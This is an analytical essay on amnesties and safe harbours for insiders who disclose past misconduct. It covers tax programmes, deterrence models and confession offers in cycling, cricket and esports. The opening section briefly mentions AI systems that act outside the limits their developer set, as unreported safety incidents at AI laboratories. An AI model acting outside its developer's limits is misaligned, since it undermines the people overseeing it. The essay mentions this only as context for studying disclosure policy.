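# Amnesties and safe harbours for insiders who disclose past misconduct

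## What a disclosure amnesty is and when accepting one makes sense

Governments, regulators, sports bodies and employers sometimes promise a lighter penalty, or none at all, to people who admit breaking the rules. In June 1919 the Red Army offered an amnesty to deserters, and more than 100,000 soldiers came back, according to historical literature cited in *Dynamic Amnesty Programs* (Kapon, 2022). Other authorities have made similar offers to tax evaders, owners of illegal guns and members of price-fixing cartels. The people who know most about misconduct are usually people the authority could punish for it, so the threat of punishment that deters misconduct also discourages them from disclosing it. The same problem arises at AI laboratories, where staff may know of AI safety incidents (events in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did so, or acted outside the limits its developer had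 set) that nobody reported at the time.

### Terms

A disclosure amnesty is a promise, usually for a limited time, not to punish past misconduct that a participant reports. The period in which people can claim it is the disclosure window. A safe harbour is a standing rule that protects anyone who reports and meets stated conditions. Germany has long had one for tax evaders. *Voluntary Disclosure Programs for Tax Evaders* (Schmittdiel, 2015) describes how evaders below a certain threshold could escape punishment by disclosing everything and paying the tax plus interest. Germany tightened the terms in 2015, setting a fine of 10 percent from €25,000 of evaded tax, rising to 20 percent above €1 million.

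Leniency is a reduced or waived penalty given in return for disclosure and cooperation. Tax officials use these terms differently. *Voluntary Disclosure Programs* (Benedek, Grote and colleagues, 2022), a manual for the International Monetary Fund, uses "amnesty" only for offers that forgive the tax itself and calls the rest voluntary disclosure programmes. By the definitions above, a programme that lifts the punishment but not the tax is an amnesty if it has a deadline and a safe harbour if it is permanent.

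A discloser is a person or organisation that reports misconduct it took part in or failed to report earlier. A whistleblower reports misconduct by others, and may or may not have taken part in it. One person can be both. An accountant who falsified the books on a director's orders and then goes to the regulator is blowing the whistle on the director and disclosing her own offence. She may need protection against dismissal as a whistleblower, but that protection does not affect her liability for the false books.

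A promise to an organisation does not by itself protect the people inside it. A company may escape a fine by reporting a bribe while the manager who paid it faces prosecution, and the company may earn this leniency partly by naming the manager. Angelucci and Han (2015), in *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, therefore treat the penalties on the firm and the employee as separate instruments, and ask how an authority should set each when the employee confesses and when the employer reports the employee. An employee who expects the company to report him in return for a lower penalty has good reason to tell it nothing. Benedek and colleagues recommend that an offer to a company also cover managers and directors who are legally liable for its taxes, and that each co-owner of a hidden asset apply separately.

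No amnesty protects an insider from every consequence of disclosure. Those that the body offering the amnesty cannot waive, such as lawsuits, penalties from other authorities, job loss and disgrace, are called collateral consequences.

### Eight choices that every scheme makes

Tax authorities have documented their experience in some detail. The OECD's *Update on Voluntary Disclosure Programmes* (2015) compares 47 countries, and Benedek and colleagues list dos and don'ts. The same choices arise in other fields, even where the right answers differ.

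1. Who qualifies. Some offers are open to individuals only, others to companies too, and some countries bar politicians and officials. The awkward case is the person whom investigators have already found. The Dutch rule, in the account of Benedek and colleagues, is that a disclosure must come before the authority knows what the taxpayer hid. South Africa excluded people under investigation and then had trouble proving that applicants had known about it.

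2. Which acts the promise covers. Tax schemes usually protect only the assets and income that the applicant lists, often only those acquired before a set date. Whatever the applicant leaves off the form stays punishable.

3. Who receives the report. It can go to the body that would otherwise prosecute, to a separate unit inside that body, or to an outsider. Benedek and colleagues propose a central unit for tax disclosures. The choice matters because the discloser is handing over evidence against himself before he knows how the recipient will use it.

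4. What the promise waives. Fines, interest and prosecution are separate items. Of the OECD's 47 countries, 19 waived penalties altogether and 26 waived criminal prosecution, by the count of Beer and de Mooij (2023), in *Coming Clean on Your Taxes*. The OECD's rule of thumb is that disclosers should pay more than if they had complied from the start and less than if the authority had caught them.

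5. What stays outside. Benedek and colleagues insist that a tax disclosure should give no protection against an investigation for money laundering, or against confiscation of the proceeds of crime. Exclusions like these are easy to defend, but each one adds to the risk that the discloser carries.

6. The deadline. A window should stay open long enough for the first applicants to receive their approvals and for others to hear that nothing bad happened to them. Some schemes raise the charge the longer people wait.

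7. Confidentiality. Taxpayers' main concern, the OECD reports, is to know exactly what will happen after a full disclosure and whether criminal charges will follow. They also fear publicity, for the sake of their reputation and sometimes their personal safety. Tax secrecy normally gives way when investigators pursue a crime other than tax evasion.

8. What happens to those who stay silent. Benedek and colleagues would have the authority treat a missed opportunity to disclose as an aggravating factor if it later finds the offence. Some amnesty laws go further and set harsher penalties for people who could have used the offer and did not.

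### What disclosure costs and what silence costs

Take an insider who took part in misconduct some time ago and is considering an offer. If he discloses, he pays whatever penalty remains under the offer, r, and bears the collateral consequences of disclosure, c_d. If he keeps quiet, there is a chance p that someone discovers the misconduct anyway. He then pays the full penalty F and bears the collateral consequences of discovery, c_p. Someone who cares only about the expected sum of money discloses when

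r + c_d < p × (F + c_p).

Suppose the full penalty is $600,000 and discovery would cost him another $400,000 in further losses, for a total of $1 million. Disclosure would cost him $200,000 in lost work and legal fees, even if the authority forgives the entire penalty (r = 0). If the chance of discovery is one in ten (p = 0.1), silence has an expected cost of $100,000. Disclosure costs twice that, so even full forgiveness of the penalty doesn't make it worthwhile. At p = 0.3, the expected cost of silence rises to $300,000, and he does better to come forward.

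| Chance of discovery (p) | Expected cost of silence | Cost of disclosure if r = 0 | Penalty r at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $200,000 | −$100,000 |
| 0.2 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| 0.3 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |

The negative figure in the first row means that the authority would have to pay the insider $100,000 to make him indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Alternatively, it could raise the full penalty from $600,000 to above $1.6 million, or cut the collateral cost of disclosure to below $100,000, most plausibly through confidentiality. But once r reaches zero, there is no penalty left to forgive. Even a seemingly generous offer can therefore attract nobody, because the authority cannot forgive the collateral cost that deters people from accepting it.

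Evidence from tax supports the weight this comparison gives to p. Swiss tax residents with hidden accounts abroad faced a sharp rise in the risk of detection when banks in 97 partner countries began to report account data automatically. *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* (2026) found that this change pushed seven in ten of the amnesty participants in its study to join the scheme. In Germany, some state governments bought data leaked by employees of foreign banks. *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr 2017) found that these purchases raised the chance of detection and led more evaders to disclose. Leniency for members of price-fixing cartels applies the same pressure from inside the group, since each member has to fear that another will report first.

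Theory suggests that most people who disclose do so because something has changed since the offence. A tax evader who comes clean normally has to give up the gain, and he has already decided once that evading was better than paying. Beer and de Mooij, reviewing earlier work by Malik and Schwab, conclude that an offer will persuade him to disclose only if his own circumstances or policy have changed.

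### Why a lighter penalty need not weaken deterrence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that letting offenders pay less if they confess does not necessarily lead more people to offend. Their model starts without any reporting. An authority examines a random share p of the population at a cost c per examination and imposes a fine F on every offender it finds. People differ in how much they gain from the harmful act, and a person commits it when the gain is at least the expected fine, p × F.

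Now the authority adds an offer: report the act, pay r for certain, and face no examination. Offenders accept if r is no greater than p × F. Suppose the authority sets r exactly equal to p × F. With the figures above, and leaving collateral consequences aside for the moment, that is 0.1 × $600,000, or $60,000. An offender now expects to lose $60,000 whether he reports or hides. Everyone who would have offended before still does, and everyone whom the fine deterred before still stays honest. (The model assumes that people report when the two options are equal. In practice the authority would set r slightly lower.)

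Self-reporting lowers the cost of enforcement. If 100 of 1,000 firms offend and each examination costs $5,000, an authority that examines a tenth of the firms at random spends $500,000 without self-reporting. With self-reporting, the 100 offenders come forward and the authority examines a tenth of the other 900, which costs $450,000. The saving is always the number of offenders multiplied by the share of firms examined and by the cost of an examination. People who dislike risk also gain, because they make a certain payment instead of risking the full penalty. Where that penalty includes prison, the threat of prison can maintain deterrence while far fewer people serve time.

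The threat of examination has to survive for any of this to work. If p falls to zero, the penalty for reporting has to fall to zero too, and nothing deters. Kaplow and Shavell set out further limits of their own:

- Handling a report costs money. If each payment costs d to collect, the net saving per offender is p × c − (1 − p) × d, which turns negative when examinations are cheap or rare.

- Some enforcement does not get cheaper when offenders confess. Police posted at a roadside to catch speeding drivers have to stand there however many drivers own up.

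- Where the authority knows that an offence took place and is looking for the culprit, one confession ends the search. The discount should then be F × (1 − p), which is large when investigators have little evidence and small once they have a lot.

Collateral consequences, which the model leaves out, are a bigger difficulty. When they are included, the penalty that leaves deterrence unchanged is p × (F + c_p) − c_d, shown in the last column of the table. At a one-in-ten chance of discovery, this penalty is minus $100,000. So where detection is weak and disclosure has serious consequences that the authority cannot control, no fine, however small, will both preserve deterrence and persuade people to disclose. The authority must either pay people to disclose or first raise the chance of discovery.

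Kaplow and Shavell thought that most real schemes offered too little for confessing. Reductions for people who confess are often modest, even where punishment for those who stay silent is far from certain. They gave this as one of three reasons why so many offenders do not come forward. The others are that people underestimate the risk or do not know they have broken a rule, and that some offenders correctly believe they are unlikely to be found. They also pointed out that the argument applies to private employers, who can treat staff who admit to drug use or pilfering more leniently than staff they catch.

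The model assumes that the harm ends with the act, but often it continues, as with a leak. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) added clean-up to the analysis. A firm that hides a violation cleans up only if the authority catches it, whereas a firm that reports always cleans up to the efficient extent. With a 10% chance of detection (p = 0.1), nine in ten hidden leaks keep running. Innes also found that self-reporting lets the government threaten non-reporters with stiffer penalties without having to impose them, since offenders in such a model report. Because the stiffer threat provides some of the deterrence, the government can spend less on enforcement. Where an undisclosed fault can do damage again, earlier repair seems a better reason for an amnesty than cheaper inspection.

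### The objection: people will expect the next one

The neutral result depends on the penalty rising with the risk of discovery. A generous offer that people expect has a different effect, because they can offend first and decide later whether to disclose.

In the same example, a would-be offender thinks the chance of discovery is equally likely to turn out to be 0.1 or 0.3. If he expects no amnesty, his expected cost of offending is $200,000, the average of $100,000 and $300,000. If he expects a free amnesty, he will keep quiet when the risk turns out low and disclose, at a cost of $200,000, when it turns out high, so his expected cost falls to $150,000. Anyone who would gain between $150,000 and $200,000 from the misconduct will now go ahead with it.

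Langenmayr built a model on this option to wait and see, tested it on the offshore disclosure programme that the United States opened in 2009, and found that the programme increased tax evasion. In her model, governments still collect more revenue, net of administrative costs. A survey of German local tax authorities, reported in the earlier version of *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*, confirmed that these costs matter. A treasury may accept more evasion in exchange for more revenue, but a safety regulator should be slower to accept more misconduct, because it exists to prevent misconduct and extra revenue doesn't make up for it.

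Beer and de Mooij compare a surprise tax amnesty with one that taxpayers anticipate. A surprise amnesty is worth offering on very generous terms, even with a negative penalty. When taxpayers anticipate the amnesty, those who would otherwise have complied start to evade, and it can pay off only if evasion does social damage beyond the lost revenue. They also cite Baer and Le Borgne's finding that amnesties in American states had raised an average of 0.7 percent of the tax concerned, and that repeated amnesties could backfire.

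Defenders of amnesties usually reply that a government should open a single window and never another. Benedek and colleagues advise this but concede that governments can hardly make the promise believable, because a later government that is short of money will be tempted to offer another amnesty. To address this problem, Beer and de Mooij suggest opening the window alongside a one-time change in enforcement, such as the start of automatic data exchange, so that the government has a reason for the offer that will not recur.

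A second reply is to punish more severely afterwards. *Amnesty, Enforcement, and Tax Policy*, a study of American state amnesties, describes the combination as a twist in the penalty schedule, lower now and higher later, which rewards prompt disclosure. People who have cleared their record also find it easier to comply from then on, since they have no old offence to hide. Here too the difficulty is getting taxpayers to believe the threat, since they know that tax administrations have a strong incentive to exaggerate how tough they will be once the window closes. The World Economic Forum's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (2015), a summary of Langenmayr's research, recommends that governments also consider raising the charge on disclosers when they expect detection to improve. In the example above, a charge of $100,000 when the risk turns out to be high would fully restore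 the original deterrent, but the offender would then be no better off for coming forward.

Schemes can also exclude repeat offenders and any act committed after the announcement. Both rules are sensible and easy to apply, and they stop people from routinely using the offer to reduce their penalties. However, they do little to deter a first offender who expects a new scheme with a later cut-off date.

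Kapon disagrees with the advice never to repeat an amnesty. In his model, the profit from an offence falls over time. A permanent offer lets offenders enjoy the profitable years and report afterwards, while a single window persuades current offenders to report but leaves later ones with no way out. The best policy is a cycle in which the penalty for offenders who report falls in steps to its minimum, jumps back up and starts to fall again. The Red Army did something similar when it alternated amnesties for deserters with periods of harsh enforcement. But the model assumes that new offenders arrive at a constant rate whatever the authority does, and that they decide only when to report. It therefore shows how to get offenders out sooner, but doesn't address the objection that the prospect of another amnesty brings more of them in.

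### Guilt, loyalty and fear

The cost comparison considers only money, but tax researchers have had to add guilt to their models to get plausible results. Beer and de Mooij give an example with a tax rate of 30 percent, a one-in-ten chance of detection and a total payment on discovery of three times the tax due. If only money mattered, everyone in the example would evade. When the model includes guilt that varies from person to person, only 23 percent do. The spread of guilt is assumed rather than measured, but guilt surely does reduce evasion.

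Guilt can also change after the event. In Schmittdiel's model, some evaders feel guiltier than they expected after filing a false return, and they are the ones who turn themselves in, even if the risk of detection has not risen. He finds that a standing offer can then raise revenue even when taxpayers know about it in advance, which is a more favourable conclusion about safe harbours than Beer and de Mooij's. The two results differ mainly over whether conscience or the risk of discovery changes a discloser's mind, and neither model can show which is more common.

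One could add guilt to the inequality as an extra cost of silence. In the worked example, an insider at p = 0.1 would come forward if relief from guilt were worth more than $100,000 to him. Loyalty and fear push the other way, because an insider who discloses often incriminates colleagues and may dread their anger, or his manager's, more than any fine. One could include these in c_d as well, but then only the insider would know its value. An authority designing an offer can look up the statutory penalty and make a fair guess at the chance of discovery, but it has no comparable way to find out how much an engineer minds betraying a colleague.

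## Professional cycling's offer of reduced bans, 2014–2015

Loyalty and fear helped to hide doping in professional road cycling for decades. Riders talked about drugs among themselves but kept quiet in public, a code of silence that people in the sport called omertà. In 2014 the world governing body, the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), offered shorter bans to people who admitted past doping. The commission that ran the scheme reported that no rider voluntarily admitted a violation (Marty, Nicholson and Haas, *Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale*, 2015). Yet in 2012 several of Lance Armstrong's former teammates had confessed and testified against him, and they got terms no better than those the UCI later offered.

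### The Armstrong case and the first commission

The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), which prosecutes doping in American Olympic sport, published its decision against Armstrong on 10 October 2012. It banned him for life and cancelled his results since August 1998, including seven Tour de France victories. Steward and Munk report in *The Rise and Fall of the UCI Independent Commission* that the evidence ran to more than 1,000 pages and included sworn testimony from 26 people, 15 of them riders. Some of the evidence concerned the UCI itself, including an allegation that Armstrong's donations were bribes for hiding positive tests.

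The UCI accepted the decision and set up the UCI Independent Commission, under the retired English judge Sir Philip Otton, to examine its own part in the affair. The commission could not compel anyone to give evidence, and potential witnesses told it that they feared further bans. Their fear was reasonable because the World Anti-Doping Code, the rulebook of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), contained no amnesty for athletes who confessed and required the UCI to pursue violations vigorously. The commission's terms of reference also included the question of whether people who admitted doping should be able to work in cycling, which gave witnesses little encouragement to confess.

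USADA proposed a truth and reconciliation process in which cyclists could describe their doping without the usual punishment. USADA, WADA and the reform group Change Cycling Now all made such a process a condition of their cooperation. USADA also wanted witnesses protected from retaliation by the UCI. The UCI objected that an amnesty would breach the Code and cost too much, according to Cycling Weekly's *UCI to set up Truth and Reconciliation framework*. It then suggested a process covering all endurance sports, and later one for cycling alone that would replace the commission. A public hearing on 25 January 2013 settled nothing, and three days later the UCI disbanded the commission. It had spent more than CHF 2 million in under two months.

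Steward and Munk advised the commission, so they give one side's account, but they accept that the UCI's legal difficulty was real. The UCI could not grant an amnesty under the Code without WADA. Even together, the two bodies could not make promises on behalf of criminal prosecutors or sponsors.

### What the second commission could offer

Brian Cookson won the UCI presidency in September 2013 after promising a new investigation. This time the UCI signed an agreement with WADA first, and the Cycling Independent Reform Commission began work in January 2014 with a budget of CHF 3 million. Dick Marty, a former Swiss state prosecutor, chaired the commission. The other members were Ulrich Haas, a specialist in anti-doping law, and Peter Nicholson, a former military officer who worked on criminal investigations. Their job was to find out how doping had become endemic and whether UCI officials had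 contributed to it, and expressly not to catch individual riders.

The Cycling Independent Reform Commission's *Terms of Reference* (2014) set a fixed ban for each kind of confession.

| Who confessed | Ban for possession | Ban for most other violations |
|---|---|---|
| Riders | 6 months | 6 months for use, evading tests or tampering; otherwise 12 months |
| Mechanics, masseurs, drivers | 6 months | 12 months |
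| Managers, team owners, coaches | 12 months | 24 months |
| Doctors | 18 months | 36 months |

A person who confessed kept his prize money and paid no fine, although the commission could still cancel his results. The ban and the confession became public. The commission could propose a further reduction, down to no ban at all, only if he informed on others or supplied other important evidence about doping. In exceptional cases it could then also keep the confession secret. Both the UCI and WADA had to approve any further reduction. A rider already serving a ban could ask for a reduction too, but he also needed the consent of the body that had prosecuted him.

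A discloser spoke to the commission in confidence and learned at the outset which fixed ban applied. If he had information about others, the commission assessed it, cleared a proposal with the UCI and WADA, and put the proposal to him. If he refused, the commission would keep his disclosures confidential and not use them to take action against him. A witness who informed on others could ask for anonymity in later proceedings. Anyone with a UCI licence who lied risked a ban of up to eight years.

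The UCI explained the offer badly. According to Cyclingnews' *Cycling Independent Reform Commission ready to go*, Marty seemed to say at the launch that witnesses could learn the length of their ban before giving evidence, and Cookson flatly denied it. Under the terms, a witness knew the fixed ban in advance but could learn of any further reduction only after he had told the commission everything. A rider who read the coverage could easily have concluded that he had to confess before learning anything about the length of his ban.

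Even a rider who obtained full secrecy would lose his protection if he doped again and the authority handling the new case independently discovered the old offence. The deal also did not protect him from action by his employer, his sponsors or the police.

### Substantial assistance

Anti-doping authorities already traded shorter bans for information before the commission existed. Article 10.5.3 of the 2009 Code allowed them to suspend up to three-quarters of a ban when the athlete gave "substantial assistance", meaning help that led to the discovery or proof of someone else's violation. An athlete facing a lifetime ban had to serve at least eight years. If the promised help did not materialise, the authority could reinstate the suspended part. The 2015 Code kept the three-quarters limit for ordinary cases but allowed WADA to agree to larger reductions in exceptional ones, including no ban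 at all.

The usual ban for a first serious offence under the 2009 Code was two years. A rider who helped to convict someone else could normally have up to three-quarters of it suspended, leaving six months. The commission offered the same six-month ban for a confession alone. This was generous by the sport's standards, but it was leniency rather than a full amnesty, which the UCI had stepped back from, as Cyclingnews noted in *UCI approves reduced sanctions for cooperation with CIRC*.

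### Who came forward and what the commission learned

Over 13 months the commission interviewed 174 people, some for a few hours and others for three days or more. A quarter had links to the UCI. Riders and former riders made up 15 percent, or about 26 people, and 16 of them, including Armstrong, agreed to be named. Only riders who had already been sanctioned offered information to get a shorter ban. Marty and colleagues wrote that, looking back, this did not surprise them.

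The terms of reference obliged all licence holders to assist, but the commission's report describes participation as voluntary. Several riders, scientists and former UCI staff refused to be interviewed. Igor Makarov, a team owner who sat on the UCI's management committee, declined repeated invitations and sent representatives. Hein Verbruggen, the UCI's president until 2005, took part, but by his own account made his cooperation conditional on the commission also examining WADA.

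The interviews showed in some detail how doping had changed. Riders had once taken large doses of erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that increases the blood's capacity to carry oxygen. In 2008 the UCI introduced the athlete biological passport, which compares a rider's blood values with his earlier results. This made large doses risky, so riders turned to very small ones. A rider who took a micro-dose in the evening could expect it to be undetectable by 6 a.m., the earliest that testers normally arrived. One rider said his doctor had limited his blood transfusions to 150 to 200 ml, whereas the big teams of the previous decade had used 500 ml bags. Interviewees put the gain from doping at 3 to 5 percent, down from 10 to 15 percent ten years before, and many thought a clean rider could now compete.

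They also described how riders obtained medical exemptions for drugs they did not need. The commission counted at least 69 doctors who had helped riders to dope between 1985 and 2014. It could not establish how many riders still doped, since one interviewee said 90 percent, another said about 20 percent, and many said they did not know. Because the report quotes people anonymously, readers cannot tell which of its accounts of doping came from riders whose own offences were already public.

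The commission's findings on the UCI are firmer. The UCI let the French rider Laurent Brochard in 1997 and Armstrong in 1999 escape punishment by accepting backdated prescriptions. In 2009 it allowed Armstrong to return to racing 13 days before the rules permitted. It had also commissioned a supposedly independent report from the lawyer Emile Vrijman on claims that Armstrong's samples from the 1999 Tour contained EPO, and then helped draft it alongside Armstrong's representatives. The commission found no evidence for the bribery allegation. Armstrong gave the UCI $25,000 in May 2002, but that was almost a year after the race at which he had allegedly tested positive, and the laboratory's reports showed suspicious samples but no positive one.

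For this part of its work the commission had many years of the UCI's own electronic records, and UCI staff had a duty to assist. It could check correspondence and payment dates without a confession. The offer of reduced bans therefore deserves little credit for the report's most damaging findings, which owe more to a new president's willingness to open his predecessors' files.

After the commission's report, the UCI announced night-time testing in special cases and a relaunched whistleblower programme, according to Cyclingnews' *UCI announces new anti-doping measures in wake of CIRC report*. Cycling Weekly's *Cookson* reports that, on the day of publication, Cookson said he did not rule out disciplinary action based on what the commission had discovered, although he acknowledged that witnesses had spoken in confidence. His remark would have given people reason to be wary of any future offer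 from the UCI.

### USADA's bargains with Armstrong's teammates

USADA had faced the same code of silence in 2012 and broken it. Armstrong's former teammates described under oath both his doping and their own, and those who were still racing received six-month bans. Marty and colleagues later complained that in "one well-known case", which they did not name, some athletes got six months and another a lifetime ban for the same behaviour. They thought such differences undermined athletes' confidence in the system. The objection is fair, but a uniform penalty would have left USADA with nothing to offer riders for their testimony.

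The two episodes are unusually easy to compare because the ban was six months in both. The commission asked riders only to confess, while USADA also asked them to testify against the most powerful man in their sport. On these terms alone, the commission's offer should have attracted more riders.

One difference was that USADA could charge the riders it approached, and its punishment of Armstrong showed what happened to a rider who did not cooperate. The commission was temporary and had instructions not to concentrate on individual offenders. It could forward evidence to the UCI for prosecution or invite a suspect to confess, but it had to find the evidence first.

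USADA also already had evidence, and each new witness added to it. Riders from Armstrong's team knew in 2012 that other people had seen them dope and that some of those people were talking. Cookson tried to create the same pressure in 2014 by urging people to come out "before someone else tells the truth about your activities," but the warning had little force while nobody was coming forward.

Federal prosecutors had closed their criminal investigation, but Marty and colleagues believe that USADA could bring its case only with the help of law enforcement. Anti-doping bodies had tested Armstrong about 200 times without ending his career. Criminal investigators can search homes, trace money and, in some countries, tap telephones, and witnesses who lie to them may go to prison. Riders told the commission that they feared criminal investigations far more than drug tests, because they could adapt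 to the tests.

Finally, USADA negotiated with people one at a time, so it could explain a rider's position to him and tell him what his testimony was worth. The commission published a general invitation and a list of bans. Marty said at the launch that the commission might approach people it believed had key information, but for the most part a rider who stayed quiet could assume the offer was meant for someone else.

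### Why the riders stayed silent

A low risk of discovery would explain much of this. If only the length of the bans mattered, the comparison in the previous section implies that a rider facing two years would accept six months only if he put the chance of discovery above one in four. The commission's figures allow a rough estimate of the real risk. In the first three years of the biological passport, 26 riders tested positive for EPO or similar drugs, in a sport with about 1,000 licensed professionals. If 20 percent of them were doping, the lower of the two guesses above, tests caught about 4 percent of the dopers each year. If 90 percent were doping, tests caught about 1 percent. The estimate covers only one family of drugs, and the guesses date from several years later, but the real risk would have to be about six times the higher figure to reach one in four.

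The risk was probably smaller still for a rider who had stopped doping. Old samples or old colleagues could expose him, but the 2009 Code generally gave authorities only eight years to bring a case. In early 2014 most offences from before 2006 were therefore too old to prosecute, so riders had least need to confess to offences from the years that the commission most wanted to hear about. The time limit was not absolute, and USADA had cancelled Armstrong's results from 14 years earlier.

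Contracts and reputation would also explain the silence. By 2014 riders' contracts commonly provided for dismissal for doping, and a bare confession to the commission led to a published ban. Team Sky had a zero-tolerance policy towards former dopers, while Garmin Sharp employed several and had a manager, Jonathan Vaughters, who had admitted his own doping. One rider told the commission that confessing made it difficult to find another team, whereas dopers who simply took their punishment often returned. If he was right, a confession could damage a career more than a conviction, and no reduction in the ban would make up for that. But he was one witness, and the commission did not follow the careers of the two groups to check.

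The third explanation is that the UCI offered reduced bans when only an amnesty would have worked. A rider with no information about anyone else could not avoid a ban by confessing, and one who had such information needed the approval of two organisations, one of which had spent years protecting Armstrong.

Under all three explanations, banned riders would apply and undiscovered riders would not, so the fact that only sanctioned riders applied does not help to choose among them. A banned rider has already lost his reputation and often his contract, and can only gain from a reduction.

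The comparison with USADA is more informative. Armstrong's teammates worked in the same sport under the same code of silence, and they too had reputations to lose. USADA offered them reduced bans rather than amnesty, and they talked. Fear of disgrace and the prospect of six months out of racing did not keep them silent once they believed the truth would come out anyway. The low risk of discovery is therefore the best-supported explanation for the silence of 2014. The comparison has serious limits, because approaching riders individually may have mattered as much as USADA's evidence, and because a rider near retirement has less to fear for his contract than one with ten seasons left.

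Cycling never tried a full amnesty, so it is unknown whether one would have brought riders forward. The first commission could promise only confidentiality and heard from almost nobody in the sport. The second offered to cut a rider's ban by three-quarters, but no riders voluntarily confessed. Waiving the whole ban might have persuaded a few people, particularly if their names had stayed secret. But a rider who expected never to be caught would still have had little reason to confess, because doing so would have put his job at risk.

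Marty and colleagues advised the UCI to investigate people it suspected of past doping, routinely re-test old samples, and offer every sanctioned athlete a shorter ban in return for substantial assistance. They did not recommend another general invitation to come forward.

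## Short confession windows in Sri Lankan cricket and Counter-Strike

No rider volunteered a confession during the 13 months cycling's commission worked, but two other sports bodies received disclosures within days. In January 2019 the International Cricket Council (ICC), cricket's world governing body, gave people in Sri Lankan cricket 15 days to report corruption they had not previously reported, and eleven came forward. In September 2020 the Esports Integrity Commission (ESIC), an association that polices cheating in professional video gaming, gave coaches ten days to admit exploiting a software fault, and about 19 seem to have done so. The ICC was looking for evidence of conversations that had left little trace, while ESIC had recordings of almost 100,000 games.

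### Cricket's 15 days

Cricket's anti-corruption codes require players, coaches and officials to report "without delay" any attempt to involve them in corruption, such as an offer of money to fix part of a match. Anyone who fails to report can be banned for up to five years. The amnesty of 16 to 31 January waived only the charge of failing to report, according to the ICC's *Statement on amnesty from Alex Marshall*. A player who had taken the money could therefore still face a charge for fixing.

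Marshall, who ran the ICC's anti-corruption work, justified the window by saying that late reports would help the investigations already under way and give the ICC a fuller picture of Sri Lanka. The window covered only failure to report, which suits that purpose. A player who turns down a fixer and then says nothing for a month has already broken the rule, so he cannot report the fixer without incriminating himself. He is also a valuable witness, because he can identify the fixer and has not cheated. Forgiving his silence does the sport little harm, while forgiving the fixers would have let them carry on playing and coaching.

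Three former Sri Lanka players already faced charges. The best known, Sanath Jayasuriya, had captained the team and later chaired its selectors. The Jersey Evening Post's *Jayasuriya handed two-year ban for breaching the ICC's anti-corruption code* reports that the ICC charged him in October 2018 with refusing to cooperate and obstructing an investigation, after its investigators had demanded to examine his mobile phones. The others were the bowling coach Nuwan Zoysa, accused of match-fixing, and Dilhara Lokuhettige, charged over a league in the United Arab Emirates. Anyone who had exchanged messages with people under investigation had reason to wonder what investigators might find on those people's phones.

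Shortly before the deadline, Scroll reported that those who stayed silent could face five-year bans if the ICC caught them. Five years was already the maximum, so the ICC had eased the consequences of reporting for a fortnight without increasing the penalty for silence.

Marshall's appeals also sounded broader than the written terms. Wisden quoted him urging people to come forward "without fear of any repercussions", but the terms waived only the charge for not reporting sooner. A player who had accepted a bribe and trusted that assurance could have given investigators the evidence to charge him.

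Lasith Malinga, then Sri Lanka's limited-overs captain, wanted players with information to speak up but could not see why the ICC was offering them an amnesty. RNZ's *Cricket* (2019) reports his view that the authorities should punish people as soon as they catch them, or spectators will keep suspecting that the match they are watching is fixed. His objection would be strong against an amnesty for match-fixing, but it is weaker against the ICC's offer, which waived only charges for staying silent, mostly against people the ICC presumably did not know about. It still has some force, because a player who stays silent for years leaves the fixer free to approach his teammates, and the amnesty let that player off completely.

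The ICC published its own count on 26 February in *Sanath Jayasuriya banned from all cricket for two years* (2019). Eleven players and other participants had brought new information, which helped several existing investigations and started some new ones. Marshall said the amnesty had "worked very well". Two months later, the barrister Stephen Harvey gave the same number of reports in *"Fixing" the problems in cricket* and said he understood that they were still under investigation. The ICC did not identify the eleven people or the new investigations in its announcement, so outsiders cannot use it to link any later charge to the amnesty.

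Compulsion played a larger part than the amnesty in Jayasuriya's case. He admitted both breaches after the ICC charged him, and accepted a two-year ban. Marshall called the power to make participants cooperate "a vital weapon" in an announcement that also included praise for the amnesty.

### The coaches' camera

In Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, knowing where the opposing team is gives a large advantage. A coach is supposed to see only what his own players see, but the fault left his camera at a fixed point on the map, from which he could look in any direction. ESIC found evidence that people had reported the fault to tournament administrators as early as 2017, at events outside ESIC's membership, but did not know what the administrators had done about it.

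After two referees made the spectator bug public in August 2020, ESIC banned three coaches on 2 September, two of whom had admitted using it. Two days later, ESIC opened an inquiry into matches going back to 2016 and invited other coaches to email confessions by 13 September. ESIC's *Esports Integrity Commission Opens Inquiry into Historical Spectator Bug Exploitation* said only that the commissioner might reduce a ban, depending on the quality of the admission. ESIC set the reductions later, after testing several models and consulting the industry, so coaches who confessed during the window did not know what reduction to expect.

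ESIC scored each coach on how often he had used the bug and for how many rounds. PC Gamer's *37 CS:GO coaches have been banned for abusing the Spectator bug* gives the bans for each score, and Mallow's (2020) *ESIC Issues Sanctions Against Almost 40 CS:GO Coaches Over Spectator Bug Exploitation* gives the reductions.

| Penalty points | Full ban | After a full confession (25% off) | After confessing before the inquiry opened (40% off) |
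|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | 5 months | 3.75 months | 3 months |
| 3 to 5 | 10 months | 7.5 months | 6 months |
| 6 to 7 | 18 months | 13.5 months | 10.8 months |
| 8 | 36 months | 27 months | 21.6 months |

A partial confession earned 12.5 percent and a rejected one nothing. Helping the investigators was worth a further 20 percent.

ESIC had expected to check about 25,000 recordings, but two match databases supplied 99,650. Software searched them for signs of the fault, and investigators then watched the suspicious games and discarded the false alarms. On 28 September, with about a fifth of the recordings reviewed, ESIC banned 37 coaches for 3.75 to 36 months (*Esports Integrity Commission Findings from investigation into CS:GO Spectator Bug Exploitation*).

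ESIC's offer was poor if judged only by the length of the ban. A coach facing ten months would benefit from a full confession only if he thought the chance of being discovered was above 75 percent. The threshold was 25 percent for a cyclist considering a six-month ban instead of two years. ESIC also published the names of those who confessed, so confessing did not spare them the disgrace. If disgrace was as bad for a coach as the full ban, the threshold rose to 87.5 percent. So many coaches confessed anyway, which suggests that they expected ESIC to find them. Some may also have hoped for a bigger reduction than they got.

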